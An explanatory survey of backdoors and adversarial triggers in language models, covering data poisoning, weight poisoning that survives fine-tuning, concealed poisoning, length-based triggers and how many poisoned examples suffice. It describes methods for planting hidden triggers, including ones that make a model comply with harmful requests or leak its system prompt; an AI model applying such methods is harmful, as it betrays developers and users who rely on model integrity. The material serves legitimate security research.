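# Backdoors and adversarial triggers in fine-tuned language models, and the access they require

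## What are backdoors and adversarial triggers?

A backdoor in a language model is a rule in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The rule makes the model produce an output chosen by an attacker when a particular trigger appears in the input, but the model otherwise behaves normally. A universal adversarial trigger is a short sequence of words or word fragments that makes a model err in a chosen way on most inputs. Someone finds the sequence by searching for it, without tampering with the model.

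In both attacks, a few words override what the model would otherwise do. The common claim that both require access to the model's weights or gradients is partly right, but it conflates several largely unrelated kinds of access.

### A film-review classifier

To build a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative, developers usually start with a pre-trained model, which a company or university has already trained on a large body of general text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of reviews that people have labelled. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained model from Google, on a standard collection of review sentences. Without any attack, their classifier labelled 92.9% of the sentences correctly.

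A tokenizer splits a review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, whose tokenizer splits "Quartz" into "Qu" and "artz". Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. The model combines these numbers with its weights, layer after layer, to compute a probability for each label.

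Training needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are. That measure is the loss, and a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the model puts 0.9 on the correct label, the loss is about 0.11; if it puts 0.01 there, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the weights change. A training step moves every weight slightly against the gradient:

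$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Kurita and colleagues went through their labelled reviews three times, with η starting at 0.00002. This kind of fine-tuning makes many small corrections to the existing weights.

The same calculation works with the weights held fixed. Someone who has the weights can compute the gradient with respect to the token embeddings instead, which indicates what changes to the words would raise or lower the loss. This is useful when searching for adversarial triggers.

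### Altering the model, or searching it

Suppose that someone has altered the film-review model before its user gets it. The model gives one of Kurita and colleagues' test sentences, a negative one about a "lifeless movie", a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting the meaningless word "cf" before "lifeless" raises the probability to 100%. The word is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on, here the label "positive", is the payload. Kurita and colleagues chose rare words because a common word such as "the" would switch on the payload in unrelated reviews, where the user would notice, and later fine-tuning would probably overwrite the word's link to the payload.

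A network's weights can encode a secret rule of this kind alongside its normal task. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) illustrates this with two networks side by side, one that classifies the input and one that detects the trigger. A final layer substitutes the attacker's answer whenever the detector fires. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has specified the model's structure, so the attacker trains the one network to do both jobs.

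Adversarial triggers work without any change to the model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) took a sentiment classifier with no backdoor and searched for three words that would make it misclassify reviews when placed in front of every one. They excluded words that express sentiment, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. The three words they found cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

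That classifier was an LSTM, a type of network older than BERT, so the figures do not apply directly to a fine-tuned pre-trained model. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a version that used embeddings from ELMo, an early pre-trained model. It did little better, as one invented four-character word cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

Both attackers minimise a loss, and the difference lies in what they are free to change. Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on review x, y for the correct label and y* for the label the attacker wants. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, state the backdoor attacker's problem in roughly this form:

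$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f(x;\theta),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f(x \oplus \tau;\theta),\, y^{*}\big)$$

The expression x ⊕ τ means a review with the trigger τ inserted. The attacker picks τ and solves for weights that give correct labels on clean reviews and the attacker's label on triggered ones. For an adversarial trigger, Wallace and colleagues solve a different problem:

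$$\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(f(t \oplus x;\theta),\, y^{*}\big)$$

To find an adversarial trigger, an attacker leaves the parameters θ exactly as untampered training set them and searches for words t that work on average over all reviews x. This differs from a backdoor, which an attacker puts into the model.

An attacker who plants a backdoor can therefore choose a trigger that looks innocent, whereas a search for an adversarial trigger finds whatever text the model is vulnerable to, which is often gibberish. The attacker can also keep a planted trigger secret, while anyone with the means to search can find a weakness in a model without a backdoor. Once someone has published an adversarial trigger, other people can use it by typing it in.

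Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in models built without malicious intent. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks are designed to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently. The argument seems right to me, but only about the network's design. A defender may still be able to find the planted rule by other means.

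### Early history

Gu and colleagues put backdoors in image classifiers. Their best-known model classified American traffic signs, and a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made it label 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues credit *BadNets* with the first backdoor in deep learning, but *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel, who hid a payload in a neural network's weights in 2013.

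Backdoors in text classifiers followed in 2019. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) trained a classifier to label negative reviews as positive when they contained a bland sentence about having watched a film. They altered about 100 of the 10,000 training reviews (1%), and the trigger worked around 95% of the time. Wallace and colleagues published their universal triggers a few months later, and in 2020 Kurita and colleagues put backdoors in pre-trained weights that other people download and fine-tune.

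The term "trigger" has since come to be used much more broadly. *You Are the Trigger* cites backdoors triggered by a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, and one triggered when somebody fine-tunes the model.

### Measuring an attack

A useful backdoor has to work when the trigger is there and stay quiet when it is not, so one number cannot describe it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, use three:

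- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload occurs.
- Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing something similar to the trigger, but not the trigger itself, on which the model behaves normally.

The invented counts below apply these measures to the film-review model, with "cf" as the trigger.

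| Test reviews | Number | What is counted | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative, no trigger | 1,000 | Correct labels | 925 | 920 |
| Negative, with "cf" added | 500 | Labelled positive | 25 | 490 |
| Negative, with "cg" added | 500 | Labelled negative | 475 | 470 |

The backdoored model has a clean accuracy of 92% (920 of 1,000), an attack success rate of 98% (490 of 500) and a near-trigger accuracy of 94% (470 of 500). A user who tests it only on ordinary reviews sees accuracy drop by half a percentage point, which is easy to attribute to chance.

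The attack success row excludes positive reviews, because labelling a positive review positive is no evidence of an attack. Kurita and colleagues follow the same rule and call their measure the label flip rate. The honest column provides a baseline. Their unpoisoned model already labelled 4.2% of negative sentences positive with the trigger words in place, so only the increase above that rate is evidence of an attack.

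Near-trigger accuracy is the least familiar of the three, and results on it differ. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and near-trigger accuracy stayed high. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), however, reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the payload in the backdoored models it examined. The models and attacks differ, so I would not generalize from either result. High near-trigger accuracy helps an attacker because testers are more likely to stumble on a backdoor that inexact triggers also activate.

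These measures are less suited to adversarial triggers. Clean accuracy cannot fall, because nobody has changed the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore report their film-review result as a drop in accuracy on positive reviews, to 29.1% when the trigger is added. Since there are only two labels, the model labelled the other 70.9% negative, but it had already mislabelled 13.8% without the trigger.

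### Kinds of access

An attacker's options depend on which parts of the system they can access. The table runs from the least access to the most, but each level doesn't necessarily include the ones before it. For example, someone who can slip reviews into a training set may be unable to query the finished model.

| Access | What it permits | Reads weights? | Changes weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text queries | Send an input and read the label or reply | No | No |
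| Queries with token probabilities | Also see how likely the model rates the possible outputs | No | No |
| Fine-tuning service | Submit examples; the provider trains a version of its model on them | No | Yes, through the examples |
| Writing training data | Place examples in a set on which someone else will train | No | Yes, through the examples |
| Reading weights | Inspect the model's numbers and compute gradients | Yes | No |
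| Writing weights | Set the numbers directly and hand over the result | Usually | Yes |

Much of the vocabulary for access comes from research on what outside auditors should be allowed to examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likens an auditor who can only query a model to someone who crash-tests a car, and an auditor who has the weights to someone who can also inspect every component. It ranks access to weights above access to token probabilities, since anyone with the weights can calculate the probabilities, and ranks both above plain queries.

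Fine-tuning doesn't fit that ranking well. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes it in white-box access, along with weights and gradients. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also lists fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access, which falls between query-only and full access. The classification may not matter much to an auditor, but it matters to an attacker because fine-tuning changes the model, while inspection does not.

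The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the American standards agency, lists what an attacker controls (training data, model parameters, source code, inputs at the time of use) separately from what the attacker knows. NIST also notes that seeing the parameters can make an attack stronger even when the attacker cannot modify them.

An attacker doesn't always need to control a model's later inputs to activate a backdoor. Some backdoors activate when the victim fine-tunes the model, and others are triggered by a phrase that ordinary users type anyway. NIST says that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, since somebody has to supply the trigger, but these exceptions make that a little too strong as a general rule.

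The older labels can hide the distinction. Dai and Chen call their attack "black-box" because they assumed no knowledge of the classifier's structure or training algorithm, but they wrote 1% of its training data, which is much more access than only being able to send queries. They changed the weights without reading them. Souly and colleagues did the same to GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model that outsiders can reach only through its provider, when they planted backdoors through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

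Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers by reading a model's weights, but did not change the weights. Some of the triggers also worked on models they had not used in the search, so an attacker does not always need the weights of the target model.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has both powers, but only over their own copy. A backdoor planted in that copy harms nobody else until someone else runs it, so the attacker still has to distribute the altered model. Poisoning training data avoids that step, because the victim trains the backdoor into the model.

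## How does poisoned fine-tuning data create a backdoor?

An attacker who can only write training examples can still plant a backdoor by mislabelling those examples consistently. For the film-review classifier, the attacker takes some negative reviews, inserts the trigger "cf" into each and labels them positive. The developer mixes these examples with unpoisoned reviews and fine-tunes the model as usual.

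### The training objective

With the trigger τ and the attacker's label y* as before, the developer's training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

Here L-clean is the summed loss on the honest pairs (x, y), and L-poison is the summed loss on the altered pairs (x ⊕ τ, y*). Minimising this total is the backdoor attacker's own problem, but the developer is now the one solving it. The developer sees a single list of labelled reviews and has no idea that it falls into two parts. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each training step becomes

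$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}\big)$$

The developer's software computes both terms, calculates how much to change each weight so that "cf" leads to "positive", and makes those changes. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the weights or gradients.

In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds a small number of examples to a fine-tuning set but cannot alter the weights, choose the training settings or interfere with deployment. The attacker still has to match the format of the data and know what outputs the model is supposed to give.

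### Why rare triggers work best

The logarithmic loss pushes up the raw score of each example's supplied label (its score before conversion to a probability) with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. If the model already gives correctly labeled reviews a p of 0.9, each one pushes with a strength of 0.1. A negative review that contains "cf" and is labeled "positive" might start at p = 0.01, so it pushes with a strength of 0.99, about ten times as hard. The poisoned reviews also all contain the unusual token "cf", so their pushes tend to reinforce one another. As the model learns to link "cf" with "positive", p approaches 1 for these reviews and their push fades.

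A rare word is also a useful trigger because an input token's embedding receives a gradient only from examples that contain the token. If no clean review contains "cf", only the poisoned examples can change its embedding. Clean accuracy hardly changes because clean reviews don't use that embedding, but it can still fall a little because the poisoned examples also shift weights that every input shares.

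Now suppose that the attacker picks "film", which appears in 3,000 honest negative reviews, and adds 100 more negative reviews containing the word but labelled "positive". A model that cannot distinguish the two groups minimises its loss by matching the proportions in the data, so it gives "positive" a probability of 100/3,100, or about 3%, and the backdoor fails. With 3,000 poisoned reviews, the probability would reach 50%, but the model would then do no better than chance on the honest negative reviews containing "film", and the developer would notice. Real models can partly memorise individual examples, so the actual results would be less clear-cut than in this calculation.

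*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested how a trigger's frequency in the training data affects a backdoor. It used six sentence structures as triggers on BERT with film-review sentences. The most common structure, which 32% of the training sentences already had, gave an attack success rate of 88.9% and a clean accuracy of 86.6%. The rarest, found in 0.01% of sentences, was better for the attacker on both measures, at 96.9% and 90.4%. The poisoned share of the data was large in these experiments, which probably helped the attacks succeed.

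### What each kind of trigger costs the attacker

Rare words and fixed sentences take almost no effort to insert, but they look odd to anyone who reads the data. Much of the later work on triggers is about making them harder to see, which requires more preparation.

To use sentence structure as a trigger, Qi, Li and colleagues parsed the training sentences, counted how often each structure occurred, and chose a rare one. They then used a paraphrasing model to rewrite a sample of sentences with that structure. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." They filtered out clumsy paraphrases. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker has to paraphrase the input into the same structure.

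Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used a writing style as the trigger. They rewrote sentences with a style-transfer model, which changes the style of a text but is meant to keep its meaning, and tried five styles, including biblical prose, Shakespeare, song lyrics and tweets. The better BERT could tell a style's rewritten sentences from the originals, the better that style worked as a trigger, with biblical prose working best and tweets worst. This suggests that a trigger has to be something the model can already pick out.

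The full method requires control of the training code as well as the data, because it adds a second loss that rewards the model for recognising poisoned examples during training. The attack success rate on BERT was 94.7% with this loss and 92.2% without it. The lower figure is the relevant one for an attacker who supplies only data.

The table compares the four triggers on BERT, using the same film-review sentences. For the style trigger, it gives the figure for the data-only attack. The last column gives the F1 score of people who tried to pick out 40 poisoned sentences from 200. F1 combines the share of poisoned sentences they found with the share of their picks that were correct, and a perfect score is 100.

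| Trigger | What the attacker needs | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Human detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | A word | 100% | 90.9% | 72.5 |
| Fixed sentence | A sentence | 100% | 90.8% | 86.8 |
| Sentence structure | A paraphrasing model | 98.2% | 90.9% | 9.9 |
| Writing style | A style-transfer model | 92.2% | 88.9% | 15.1 |

Unpoisoned BERT had a clean accuracy of 92.2% in the experiments for the first three rows and 91.7% in the style experiments. Poisoning with a style trigger therefore lowers clean accuracy by nearly three points, which a careful developer might notice.

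Abstract triggers also seem to need more poisoned data. The structural attack poisoned 20% of the training set, roughly 1,400 of its 6,920 sentences. Qi, Li and colleagues chose the share that gave the highest success without much loss of accuracy, so 20% is not a minimum, but few outsiders could write a fifth of a training set. The attack succeeded less often on an LSTM (93.1%) than on BERT, and a separate test found that the LSTM was much worse at telling the structures apart. Better language models may be easier to backdoor in this way because they are better at recognizing sentence structure.

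These triggers are still standard test cases. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) evaluates a method for removing backdoors triggered by rare words, a fixed phrase or a rare sentence structure, with each trigger inserted into 10% of the examples outside the target class.

#### Input length

Wen and colleagues found that an input's length can serve as a trigger, which requires no change to the text. BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes tokens in parallel, so designers have to supply each token's position. These positions also give the model information about the input's length.

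The attacker collects or writes ordinary texts that are long enough and gives them the wrong label. With only 90 such texts, the attack success rate averaged 91.4%, although it varied considerably between runs. With about 5% of the training set poisoned, the success rate approached 100%. On the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.0%.

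Wen and colleagues found that the model was responding to how far apart the tokens appeared to be, rather than to wording peculiar to the long texts. They took a model with a backdoor set for inputs of 90 tokens or more and gave it inputs of 30 to 60 tokens. They kept the words the same but widened the spacing between the numbers that encode their positions. Doubling the spacing raised the share of inputs given the attacker's label from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the share to 100%. Shifting every position by the same amount had no effect.

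Most datasets contain clean long texts, so length is a less rare trigger than a token like "cf". Wen and colleagues tested whether adding 100 correctly labelled long texts would cancel the poison. The success rate fell to 78.1% for a backdoor triggered by one exact length, but was still 94.9% for one triggered by any length above a threshold. The model also learns the exact length imprecisely, so inputs about a token longer or shorter sometimes trigger the payload.

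The attacker has to estimate length as the victim's tokenizer would count it, which is easier for open-weight models than for closed ones. But nobody has to insert a trigger later, because a conversation can grow until it crosses the threshold. In one experiment, crossing it made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives an assistant, even when that prompt had not appeared in the poisoned data. Wen and colleagues also used a long conversation to trigger a tool call that would email the chat history, but they present this as a proof of concept and do not claim that it works reliably.

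#### A person's voice

*You Are the Trigger* (October 2026) uses a particular person's voice as the trigger for a backdoor in a speech model. The attacker again supplies nothing once the model is in use, because the target activates the backdoor by speaking. But this attacker controls the fine-tuning process, not just some of the data. The attacker first trains the model to tell speakers apart, then trains it on the target's recordings paired with false transcripts.

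Two minutes of real recordings of the target speaker, combined with 18 minutes of cloned speech, gave an attack success rate of 90.2% on Whisper-medium, a transcription model from OpenAI, and 97.0% on NVIDIA's Parakeet. The payload appeared for 1.7% of other speakers' clips on Whisper and for none on Parakeet. Simply relabelling the target speaker's recordings, the approach closest to data poisoning, could also teach a fixed payload, but the backdoor was less selective. The main attack also raised Whisper's word error rate from 6.7% to 13.2% on one set of recordings not used in training.

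### Poisoned examples that omit the trigger

A developer who discovers that "cf" makes a model classify reviews as positive can search the training data for "cf" and delete the examples that contain it. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that evades this search, but the attacker does need gradients.

The attacker looks for a training example p that lacks the trigger but still teaches the model to respond to it. Let g be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on p, and let L-adv be the attacker's loss, which is low when the model mislabels sentences that contain the trigger. One training step on p changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg. For a small step, the attacker's loss becomes approximately

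$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta g) \;\approx\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \;-\; \eta\; g\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

The attacker therefore wants a text whose training gradient g points in much the same direction as the gradient of L-adv. An example that contains the trigger naturally has such a gradient. Text without the trigger can have one too, because training on different words changes many of the same weights.

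Wallace and colleagues start from examples that contain the trigger phrase and replace tokens one at a time until none of the phrase's tokens remain. To choose each replacement, they calculate how changing the text would alter the effect of a training step on L-adv. This requires differentiating through a gradient, so the result is called a "second-order gradient."

Wallace and colleagues computed these gradients on stand-in models rather than on the victim's model. They trained several stand-ins from different random starting points, stopped them at different stages, and averaged the gradients across them. They then tested the poison on freshly trained models. However, the stand-ins had the same architecture as the victim, and they did not test the attack with mismatched architectures. The calculation also mixed the poison with batches of the training data, so a real attacker would need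 that data or something like it.

Poisoned fine-tuning examples can create a backdoor without containing the trigger phrase, but the attack is weaker. "Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models" tested this on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, fine-tuned on 67,439 phrases and sentences from film reviews. The trigger was the title of a James Bond film. Fifty poisoned examples that contained the title produced a 100% attack success rate, while fifty that omitted it produced 49%. In both cases, accuracy on other text fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. Text generation was harder to manipulate than classification. Nearly 20% of a language model's continuations about a particular phone were negative after training with 150 poisoned examples that did not name it.

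Poisoned examples that hide the trigger still read strangely, as in "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice". Whether a developer would catch them depends on how the developer screens the data.

### How many poisoned examples are enough?

Work on classifiers mostly reported the poisoned share of a dataset. Later work attacked language models that follow instructions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan and colleagues (2023) attacked T5, a Google model that maps one text to another, by poisoning the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. According to Souly and colleagues, about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make chosen words and phrases carry negative sentiment. Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned human feedback instead, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Developers collect people's preferences between answers, train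 a reward model to predict them, and use that model's scores to train the assistant. The attacker corrupts those preferences.

If a backdoor's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, larger models should be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to write more of it. Souly and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with the largest pre-training poisoning experiments at that point.

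#### Pre-training

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter for every size, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the amount of data set by that rule. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. With three random seeds for each configuration, they trained 72 models in total.

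The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger increased the perplexity of each model's text, meaning how improbable the text was. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeable garbling. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

A second set of experiments resumed the training of Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters, and used a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When a training step contained many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate steps.

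#### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples remained the main factor in whether the attack succeeded. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved normally every time without the trigger and 93% of the time with a similar but wrong trigger.

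In that run, a user would have learned little about the poisoning from ordinary tests. The poisoned model's accuracy on an easy set of science questions was 75%, down from 95% for the original Llama. But this drop was not a reliable sign of poisoning, because fine-tuning on the same amount of unpoisoned data lowered accuracy to 50%. Each test had only 100 questions, and some of the drop came from the models' difficulty with the multiple-choice format.

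Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service produced the same pattern. The language-switching backdoor reached over 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests needed more poisoned examples than on Llama. Souly and colleagues could not explain this difference because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

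They also fitted a formula to the language-switching results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 10%, which soon outweighs any growth in n. Solving for β shows that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The constants are rounded, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the weak dependence on n is more reliable than any particular prediction.

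The number of poisoned examples needed probably stayed nearly constant because the triggers were rare. Ordinary data almost never contains these strings, so extra clean examples do not contradict the link between the trigger and the backdoor behavior. With a common trigger such as "film", clean examples would contradict that link, and the poisoned share of the data should matter. Extending the finding to common triggers would therefore need separate evidence.

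The claim that the number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant also assumes fixed training settings, which the victim usually chooses. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate (the step size) to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number needed to pass 80% success rose from 20 to 90. On Llama, poison spread evenly through the data worked best, and poison concentrated at the start mostly failed because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Developers normally shuffle their data, which helps the attacker by spreading the poison out.

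### Getting examples into the training set

An attacker can easily write a few hundred documents, but getting a developer to train on them can be harder, depending on the kind of data.

Pre-training data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can post. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used pre-training collection, far more than 250 documents. Outsiders can also contribute to some fine-tuning data. Wallace and colleagues note that developers often take labels from users, such as when people mark emails as spam, and that crude poisoning has already hit Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

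It is harder to judge how easily an outsider could poison a private fine-tuning set. A company might write its own examples or hire contractors. Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers could infiltrate those contractors, but acknowledge that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less. Their experiments show what happens once poisoned examples are in the set, but not how often an outsider could get them there, because they wrote and submitted the data themselves. A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service can add poisoned examples directly, because the customer supplies the whole dataset, but the backdoor then exists only in the customer's own version of the model.

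## How can a backdoor in downloaded weights survive the user's own fine-tuning?

In weight poisoning, an attacker publishes model weights that already contain a backdoor, without needing to place anything in the user's training data. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the attacker could pose as a mirror site for a well-known model, or offer a version supposedly specialised for some field. But many users fine-tune downloaded weights on their own clean examples, which may erase the backdoor before anyone can exploit it.

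### The two-level problem

Write FT(θ) for the weights a user ends up with after fine-tuning a model that started at θ. Let L-P be the poisoning loss, which is low when the model gives triggered inputs the attacker's label. Kurita and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_P\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

The attacker chooses the starting weights, and the user controls everything after that. The fine-tuned model also has to do the user's task about as well as one built from untampered weights, or the user will become suspicious.

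FT itself minimises the user's fine-tuning loss L-FT, so the attacker's optimisation problem contains a second one. To solve it exactly, the attacker would have to repeat the user's whole training run for every candidate θ, without knowing the user's learning rate or optimiser. A simpler method, plain poisoning, ignores FT and trains the weights on poisoned examples until L-P(θ) is low. The backdoor then works when the weights are released, but this method does nothing to protect it from the user's fine-tuning.

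Kurita and colleagues instead ask what a single step of the user's training does to the backdoor. That step changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L-FT. The small-step approximation behind the concealed poisoning attack gives the effect on the poisoning loss:

$$L_P(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{FT}) - L_P(\theta) \;\approx\; -\eta\,\nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}$$

The error shrinks with η². In the concealed attack the attacker chose a training example, but here the attacker chooses the weights.

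For example, a model might have only two weights, with a poisoning loss gradient of (1, 0), a fine-tuning loss gradient of (−0.5, 1) and η = 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, so the user's step raises the poisoning loss by −0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05. The step adds 0.05 to the first weight, which raises the poisoning loss by the same amount, and subtracts 0.1 from the second weight, which doesn't affect the poisoning loss.

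Each step raises the poisoning loss by only 0.05, but the user takes many such steps. If the user's gradient were (0.5, 1) instead, each step would lower the poisoning loss by 0.05, and the user's fine-tuning would strengthen the backdoor.

### A penalty on conflicting gradients

The remedy is to look for weights where the two gradients don't conflict. Kurita and colleagues add a penalty to the poisoning loss and call the method RIPPLe, for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning:

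$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; -\nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}\big)$$

In the example above, the penalty is 0.5λ. The penalty is zero when the dot product is zero or positive, and λ sets how much a conflict counts relative to the strength of the backdoor. The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives. Kurita and colleagues skipped part of that calculation by treating the user's gradient as a constant, which made no difference in their preliminary tests.

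The penalty applies only to the gradients at the published weights. As the user trains, the weights move and both gradients change, so the penalty does not guarantee that later steps will be as harmless to the backdoor as the first.

### Embedding surgery

Kurita and colleagues' other technique relies on the trigger being rare. Ordinary film reviews almost never contain "cf", so the attacker's embedding for it is likely to survive fine-tuning.

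The attacker first fits a simple word-count classifier to find ten words that strongly indicate the target label. The scoring favours common words, which are more likely to mean the same thing in another dataset. For positive reviews, Kurita and colleagues expected words like "great" and "amazing". The attacker then fine-tunes a clean copy of the model, averages the embeddings of those ten words, and replaces the embedding of "cf" with the average. RIPPLe training starts with this new embedding.

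The user's own fine-tuning probably helps the backdoor survive, because it teaches the model that words of praise indicate a positive review, and the trigger's embedding is close to the embeddings of those words.

The order of the two techniques mattered. In a test with harsher fine-tuning, surgery followed by RIPPLe flipped 63.1% of labels, compared with 34.9% for RIPPLe followed by surgery and 38.6% for surgery alone.

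To do this, the attacker needs to read and write the weights of a pre-trained model and compute gradients on it, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. The attacker also needs the user's fine-tuning data or a labelled dataset for a similar task. Many users fine-tune on public datasets, so the attacker may well have the same data. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or training settings.

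### Results on BERT

Kurita and colleagues inserted trigger words into half of their poisoning examples, trained BERT on them, and then fine-tuned the result on clean data as a user would. The table shows two of their tasks, classifying film-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset) and detecting spam in Enron emails. The attacker had the user's actual data for the spam task, but used longer reviews from IMDb as a stand-in for the film-review sentences. The clean score is accuracy for reviews and the average of the two classes' F1 scores for spam.

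| User's task | Attack | Labels flipped by the trigger | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 4.2% | 92.9 |
| Film reviews | Plain poisoning | 14.5% | 83.1 |
| Film reviews | RIPPLe | 99.8% | 92.7 |
| Film reviews | RIPPLe with embedding surgery | 100% | 92.2 |
| Enron spam | None | 0.4% | 99.0 |
| Enron spam | Plain poisoning | 97.1% | 41.0 |
| Enron spam | RIPPLe | 0.4% | 98.8 |
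| Enron spam | RIPPLe with embedding surgery | 57.8% | 98.8 |

With IMDb reviews as the substitute for the user's data, the penalty raised the share of flipped labels from 14.5% to 99.8%, but plain poisoning did unusually badly on that dataset. With Yelp or Amazon reviews instead, plain poisoning also flipped 100% of labels, and the penalty only improved clean accuracy by one or two points.

Kurita and colleagues then made the user's fine-tuning harsher, with a learning rate 2.5 times as high and smaller batches. RIPPLe's success fell to 29.6% with IMDb as the stand-in, 14.3% with Yelp and 10.3% with Amazon, and plain poisoning did better in the last two cases. Adding embedding surgery kept success between 50% and 56% for all three. So when fine-tuning changes the weights a lot, most of the protection seems to come from the trigger's undisturbed embedding and not from the penalty alone. The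 harsher settings also lowered accuracy by two points for an honest user, so they are an imperfect defence.

A trigger can also be a real name. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers and, with full knowledge of the user's data, again flipped 100% of labels while clean accuracy stayed at 92%. A firm could use such a backdoor to make a classifier label reviews of its products as positive, since reviewers would supply the trigger whenever they named the firm.

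#### The failure on spam

RIPPLe's 0.4% on Enron matches the rate for an unpoisoned model, so no measurable backdoor survived. Plain poisoning reached 97.1%, but its clean score fell to 41.0, and was 41.0 again when the attacker used a different spam collection as the stand-in. This suggests that the model calls nearly every email legitimate, with or without a trigger, in which case the 97.1% reflects a broken classifier and not a backdoor.

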